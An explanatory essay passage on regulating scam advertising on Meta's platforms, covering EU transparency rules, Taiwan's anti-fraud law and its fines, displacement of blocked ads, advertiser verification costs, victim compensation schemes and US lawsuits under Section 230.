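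Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and its possible error rate. It doesn't specify that errors include missed abuse, so a platform might report only its wrongful removals. The rate of wrongful removals can also look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta reported in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and later that about 91% of its removals on Facebook were correct. Both statements would be true of a platform that had 100 billion posts and removed 1 billion, 90 million of them wrongly.

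The Commission has begun to enforce the transparency rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its ad repository and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. PPC Land (2026) notes that the fine was far below the maximum of 6% of yearly turnover. In its October 2025 preliminary decision criticising Meta's reporting tools, the Commission also found that researchers had inadequate access to public data.

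American investors get less detail about scams. In its filings with the US securities regulator, Meta states that its work against illicit advertising does "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect "may be material" (large enough to matter to investors), but it doesn't say how much revenue it loses. When Reuters asked about the regulator's investigation into financial scam ads, Stone referred it to this passage, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprints. Meta's managers had more information, since they had set yearly targets for the share of revenue that came from banned ads.

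In February 2026 a congressional letter asked Meta how many people it employs to prevent fraud and how often it responds to users' complaints (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). The response rate would be worth publishing every quarter, because a platform that ignores a scam a user has reported can't blame its detector.

### A model disclosure

An operator could publish the essential figures about scam ads in eight lines. The invented entries below continue the example of the platform that earns $1 billion a quarter.

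| Line | Entry for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Definition | Any paid ad that deceives people out of money or data, even if the platform's rules allow it |
| Prevalence | 5.0% of impressions (95% interval 4.6% to 5.4%), from 12,000 that an outside firm drew at random and judged |
| Blocks and removals | 60 million ads blocked before they ran; 9 million removed later, after 2.5 billion impressions |
| Revenue by risk | $50 million from advertisers that scored 50% or more, 72% of it from scams |
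| User reports | 2 million valid reports, 70% of them acted on, half within a day |
| Wrongful bans | 3,000 honest advertisers banned, 2,400 of them restored |
| Money returned | $12 million to victims, out of about $60 million earned from scams |
| Changes in method | New training for reviewers; the old method would have given a prevalence of 4.7% |

An operator that games one of these figures will often leave evidence in another. If it makes reporting harder, valid reports will fall but prevalence won't. If staff delete only the ads that regulators search for, removals will rise but prevalence will hardly change. Judging a sample of impressions is also affordable. At five minutes each, 12,000 impressions take 1,000 hours, or about two reviewers working full-time for the quarter.

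Operators may object that detailed figures help abusers. This is a real risk if the figures show where a detector is weakest. A scammer who learned that a platform catches 90% of fake investment ads but only 5% of subscription traps would know which to run, and figures for each country would show where to run them.

Scammers can't learn this from the eight lines, which cover every kind of scam together and appear after the quarter has ended. Nor can they learn which features of an ad the detector checks. They can already learn more by submitting an ad and seeing whether it runs, as Horwitz did in 20 minutes. Meta publishes prevalence for nudity and violence, although people who post that material also try to avoid detection. Its threat reports also describe individual scam networks in detail. More sensitive breakdowns, by country or type of scam, could go to regulators and to the researchers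 they approve under Article 40.

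## What changes when the operator has to pay for what it misses?

Better published figures would show how much an operator earns from abuse but would not reduce those earnings. In 2024 Taiwan's regulators targeted the earnings by threatening to fine Meta for every scam ad from an advertiser it had not verified, and Meta verified its advertisers there. Scam ads fell in Taiwan, but many of the blocked ads then ran in countries where Meta risked no such fine.

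### How Taiwan raised the cost of a scam ad

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social networks to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also privately told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for and got more time, but in the following months it didn't fix the problem to the regulators' satisfaction, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management.

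In July 2024 Taiwan passed a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which the Taipei law firm Winkler Partners explains in its guide *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Since January 2025, Google, Meta, TikTok and the owner of the messaging app LINE have had to verify who publishes each ad and who pays for it, and disclose this to users. Once a platform learns of a suspected scam ad, or the authorities notify it of one, it has 24 hours to take the ad down and must suspend the advertiser's account. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate the victims jointly with the scammer. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), and the Ministry of Digital Affairs can impose them per ad. For serious violations, it can impose larger fines or restrict access to the platform.

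The duty to verify applies to every ad, so a platform can break it even if no one has reported a scam. But the platform owes victims compensation only if it knew about the ad and left it up, so a detector set to miss scams would not by itself make the platform liable to them.

Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Before the law, about 18% of Meta's advertising revenue there, or $342 million a year, came from ads that broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. That puts its total advertising revenue in Taiwan at about $1.9 billion a year, so fines on about 10,600 ads would have equalled a year's revenue. The government's scanner had counted more than seven times that many risky investment ads in a single week of 2024. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan and that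 leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Worldwide, by contrast, it expected penalties of at most $1 billion, while higher-risk scam ads brought in $7 billion a year.

In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two ads that did not disclose who was behind them. In June it fined Meta another NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 cases, Taipei Times (2025) reported. The June fine was about $22,000 a case, an eighth of the sum in Meta's notes.

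A third fine, of NT$2.5 million, was for missing the 24-hour deadline on ads that Taipei's city government had reported. The city had sent its notices on paper, and Meta said typing in the web addresses led to errors, such as confusing the number 0 with the letter O. The ministry told Meta to streamline its process and opened an electronic reporting system to local governments (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*).

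Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 in 2025. Before the law, Meta earned that much from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan in about 15 hours. In August 2026 the ministry fined the company NT$5 million twice on the same day, once over ads with AI-generated likenesses and once over its handling of scam ads. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬*. A day later, opposition legislators complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case and called on the ministry to impose the maximum of NT$100 million (三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢*).

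Total fines could be small because the law deters offences, not because it is weak. But Meta's calculation depended on a fine of $180,000 an ad, and its staff may reach a different answer if they come to expect $1,000 an ad.

### Did scam ads fall by 96% or by 29%?

The ministry told Reuters in December 2025 that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in the markets that require verification, scam ads immediately fell by at most 29%.

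Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Meta tested verification alone. The ministry's figures cover everything Taiwan did over about a year, including the 24-hour deadline, a portal where citizens report ads, and its AI scanner. If verification removed 29% of investment scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest to reach 96%. The ministry also reported on two kinds of scam the government had prioritized, while Meta's figure was for scam ads in general.

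The scanner may also exaggerate the fall. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, platforms turn the fraud patterns that the government reports into training data and detection rules. This helps users, but it makes platforms best at blocking the ads the government already recognises. A scam that neither system recognises stays up and doesn't appear in the ministry's figures.

Meta's removals suggest that scammers haven't given up on Taiwan. The company removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, including more than 3.1 million in 2026, according to 蘇 (2026), in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. That works out to about 355,000 a month up to the end of 2025 and about 477,000 a month since. Meta's detector may have improved, or scammers may be submitting more ads. Either way, the 96% doesn't mean scammers are making 96% fewer attempts.

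### Where the blocked ads went

An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software decides how to divide the budget. Suppose a scammer spends $900 a day on an ad aimed at Taiwan, Malaysia and the Philippines, and the software spends $300 in each. If Taiwan requires verification and the scammer doesn't provide it, the software can spend $450 in each of the other two. The ad disappears in Taiwan, but Meta still earns $900, and people in Malaysia and the Philippines see the ad 50% more often.

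After Taiwan's law took effect, Meta's staff found that revenue from blocked ads was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries". They added in the same March 2025 document, "This would go for harm as well". Meta therefore recovered much of its lost Taiwanese revenue from other countries.

A fake investment ad that Horwitz tested in 2025 shows how easily scam advertisers can switch countries. Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification, so he chose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil instead (Taipei Times, 2025).

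Some scams are harder to move to other countries. An ad that uses a Taiwanese celebrity's face and is written in Chinese for Taiwanese readers would attract few victims in Brazil. The documents Reuters describes don't give the share of blocked ads that moved, so Taiwan's law could have reduced scam ads worldwide by anything from zero to the full reduction in Taiwan.

Displacement also gives other governments a reason to act. Meta staff prepared a briefing for Zuckerberg warning that if enforcement in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries were likely to crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw it. Staff also concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", Meta would mostly be moving scams elsewhere.

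### What would verifying everyone cost?

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser in the world would cost about $2 billion. It could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those that failed, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. The documents indicate that Meta could introduce the check in any country in less than six weeks, so money was a bigger obstacle than engineering.

The 4.8% is an upper estimate. It would include honest businesses that never complete the check, as well as scammers. Meta would also recover some of the loss by selling the slots to other bidders.

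The $2 billion estimate is harder to interpret. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At that price, checking the 11 million advertisers cited in the lawsuit over Potential Reach would cost about $220 million. The $2 billion may also include software and staff, or checks on the many new accounts Meta gets each year. Stone said Meta turned the supplier down because its process took too long, regardless of price.

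Verification could also reduce the income from Meta's paid badge for businesses, which costs up to $349.99 a month and includes an identity check. Managers worried that fewer companies would pay for it if every advertiser had to pass a check anyway.

Google began moving to universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. In November 2026, Meta had verified about half of its advertisers. Google's decision shows that a large advertising company can afford universal verification, but not how much fraud it prevents. In 2025, Google still blocked or removed 8.3 billion rule-breaking ads worldwide and suspended 24.9 million accounts.

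Meta argues that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". Its tests support the first point, since a 29% fall leaves most scam ads running. Scammers can also do what Horwitz did and rent accounts that belong to verified companies. But verification is still valuable if it removes more than a quarter of scam ads, and Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that such checks were "commonly understood to be effective". One of their analyses found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details.

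In late 2024, Meta staff proposed that the company voluntarily announce a plan to verify all advertisers, which would let it set its own timetable and definition of verification. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents Reuters saw do not include a reason. Meta chose a "reactive only" approach instead, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. In Hong Kong, staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a Meta lobbyist wrote to colleagues that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". Hong Kong's regulators said the agencies behind the charter had no power to require verification.

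Liability could change this calculation. One internal analysis estimated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to the $9.9 billion that worldwide verification might cost in its first year if both of Meta's estimates were right. If a few more large markets adopted such rules, and verification prevented enough of the losses, verifying everyone could become the cheaper choice.

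### Who repays the victim?

A fine goes to the government, so a victim can lose their savings even when the operator is fined. Some countries instead require companies to compensate victims, but most of these schemes place the cost on banks.

| Place | Who repays the victim | When | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The platform, jointly with the scammer | The platform knew of the ad and did not act in time | In force |
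| EU payment rules | The bank, which may reclaim the money from a platform | A fraudster posed as the victim's bank; the platform pays only if it ignored a notice | Final vote due on December 14, 2026 |
| Britain | The sending and receiving banks, half each | A fraudster tricked the victim into making a bank transfer; up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | The bank, or failing that the phone company | The victim fell for certain phishing scams and the company broke a specified duty | In force since December 2024 |
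| Australia | Any bank, phone company or platform that broke its duties | The breach contributed to the loss | Passed in February 2025; applies to an industry once the government designates it |

Britain's scheme gives banks a strong reason to delay suspicious payments, but because banks bear the whole cost, Meta has no reason under the scheme to remove the ad that started the fraud. The Online Safety Act of 2023 includes a separate duty for the largest platforms to tackle fraudulent ads, but that duty depends on further rules from the regulator, Ofcom.

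Singapore's compensation scheme also excludes platforms, although its police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Singapore regulates platforms separately. After questions from Reuters in 2025, its authorities asked Meta for a formal explanation and said they would broaden verification, including by using facial recognition to stop people from impersonating public figures.

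Under the EU's new rules, a bank that has refunded a customer will be able to recover the money from a platform that was told of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). EU payment law has not made platforms liable before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Payment Services Directive 3*.

However, the platform pays only if the bank has to refund the customer first. The impersonation refund covers fraud by someone posing as the victim's own bank, but not by someone posing as an investment adviser, a courier or a relative (The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026)). Suppose an Instagram ad persuades someone in Lisbon to transfer €5,000 to a fake investment firm. The payment counts as authorised, so the bank would usually owe nothing and would have nothing to reclaim from Meta, even if Meta had ignored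 ten reports about the ad.

Another part of the package may do more against investment scams. It will allow large platforms and search engines to carry financial services ads only from companies that a regulator has authorised. In the Reuters test, Meta's Australian filter applied a similar check and blocked the ad that ran in Britain.

National governments approved the payment rules by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), and a committee of the European Parliament backed them on December 1. The rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so probably from autumn 2028 at the earliest.

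The EU can act sooner under the Digital Services Act. If the European Commission confirms its preliminary finding on scam ads, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so the maximum fine is about $12 billion, more than Meta earns in a year from higher-risk scam ads. The Commission suggested that Meta find effective ways to identify who is behind its ads, such as verifying advertisers. The fine would be for inadequate precautions, so it would not rise with each ad as Taiwan's fines do, and none of it would go to victims.

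### The American lawsuits

No US law requires Meta to verify all its advertisers, so American governments and consumer groups rely mainly on general laws against deceiving consumers. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud. Meta said it strongly disagreed. The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County followed in May and Rhode Island in October.

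Santa Clara County's complaint cites Meta's penalty bid for suspected scammers and alleges that scam ads raise auction prices for honest small businesses. If so, those businesses would gain from stricter enforcement as long as Meta didn't ban them by mistake. The county is seeking restitution for victims, civil penalties (higher where the victims are elderly) and an order to stop the practices (BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026)). BLB&G is one of the law firms representing the county.

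Rhode Island's complaint describes an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. If that is correct, Meta can hardly argue that the scam was too well disguised to find. The state also asks the court to consider appointing a receiver, an auditor or a monitor to oversee Meta's compliance. No court had ruled on the state's allegations by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Rhode Island Says Meta Ads Posing ‘Higher Legal Risk’ Generated $7 Billion* (2026). Horwitz and Paul reported that Stone accused the state's attorney general of refusing to discuss how Meta protects people there and of hiring an outside law firm "to concoct a lawsuit".

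A monitor could matter more than the money, which would cover only past ads. The monitor's value would depend largely on the terms, since a monitor who saw only removal totals would learn little.

### How Section 230 applies to paid ads

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. It makes no exception for content that the service was paid to show, so courts have applied it to ads as well as ordinary posts. It also overrides conflicting state laws, so it can block a claim by a state government. It does not protect services from federal criminal law.

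A 2009 case against Google shows how far the protection can go. Jenna Goddard sued over ads that she said led people to fraudulent mobile phone subscriptions. She argued that Google helped create the ads, because its keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". A federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that the tool was neutral and that advertisers chose whether to use its suggestions.

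Later plaintiffs have had more success by suing over what the platform itself did. Christopher Calise and Anastasia Groschen, who had bought goods from fraudulent advertisers on Facebook, filed a proposed class action against Meta. In June 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim but not their claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms of service to act against scam ads. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the terms contained an enforceable promise. A company could avoid such claims by promising less in its terms.

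The same month, a federal judge in California let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest continue his suit over Facebook ads that used his image to promote fake investments. The judge found a factual dispute about whether Meta's advertising tools were neutral or had contributed to the content of the ads. This was an early ruling, so Forrest still had to prove his case.

AI may make it harder for Meta to call its tools neutral. Google's keyword tool suggested a couple of words, whereas Meta's Advantage+ writes whole versions of an ad. It offered Horwitz ten versions of the ad for his fake scheme, and Zuckerberg has said that such tools could produce about 4,000 versions of an ad and test which works best. Under Section 230, a service loses its protection for content that it helped to develop. Rhode Island and Santa Clara County both allege that Meta helped to create scam ads, perhaps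 partly to fit this exception. Meta could answer that the scammer supplied the lie and the software only reworded it. The case would then depend on whether the software added anything that made the ad deceptive, which the records of a particular ad might show.

Rhode Island also accuses Meta of misleading the public about its work against scams. Section 230 gives weaker protection here because these are Meta's own statements. But the judge in the Match case dismissed claims about fraudulent accounts under Section 230, even though Match itself had sent the notices. A plaintiff therefore can't be sure that pointing to the company's own conduct will overcome a Section 230 defense.

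### What heavier liability does to honest advertisers

An operator that faces a larger penalty for missing abuse will ban people on weaker evidence. The table applies the earlier comparison of costs to three fine amounts from Taiwan. It assumes that a scam ad and an honest ad each earn the operator $100, that the government fines the operator for 1% of the scam ads that run, and that nothing else affects the decision.

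| Fine per scam ad | Expected fine | The operator blocks an ad when the chance of a scam is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (the legislators' average) | $10 | Never |
| $22,000 (the 23 cases in June 2025) | $220 | 45% |
| $180,000 (the threat in Meta's notes) | $1,800 | 6% |

The smallest fine changes nothing, but the largest would make the operator block ads with only a 10% chance of being scams, which means blocking nine honest ads for every scam. In the earlier example, the best threshold for society was between 25% and 50%, so a fine can be too high as well as too low. The chance of being caught matters as much as the amount. If the government caught 22% of scam ads, a $1,000 fine would have the same effect as a $22,000 fine when it catches 1%.

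Small advertisers would probably bear most of the wrongful bans. Suppose leaving a scammer in place costs the operator a net $100. The operator would then ban an advertiser that brings in $10 when the chance of fraud passes 9%, but one that brings in $1,000 only when it passes 91%. A new business also has a short record, which makes it harder for a detector to tell it from a new scam account.

Taiwan's law reduces the problem by tying its largest threatened fine to unverified advertisers. An honest shop that the detector suspects can show its identity papers and keep advertising, which harms it much less than a ban. That option would disappear if the fine applied to every scam ad, even those from verified advertisers.

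Taiwan's law also makes the problem worse because a platform that suspends an account to comply with it doesn't have to compensate the owner for the resulting losses, even if the owner was honest. Section 230 has a similar effect in the United States because it also protects services that remove material in good faith. Operators in Taiwan therefore pay for some of the abuse they miss but little for their wrongful bans, while operators in the United States often pay for neither.

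The ministry reported falls in scam ads but not how many honest advertisers platforms turned away, so the harm to those advertisers is unclear. In June 2026 Meta promised to find and restore social media accounts in Taiwan that it had recently suspended by mistake, and it had restored nearly 90% of them by June 17, according to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026). That announcement doesn't link the mistake to the fraud law, and the accounts may have belonged mostly to ordinary users. Platforms could add counts of rejected advertisers, appeals and reversals to the yearly transparency reports that the law already requires, which would show whether they are also turning away honest small businesses as they reduce scam ads.
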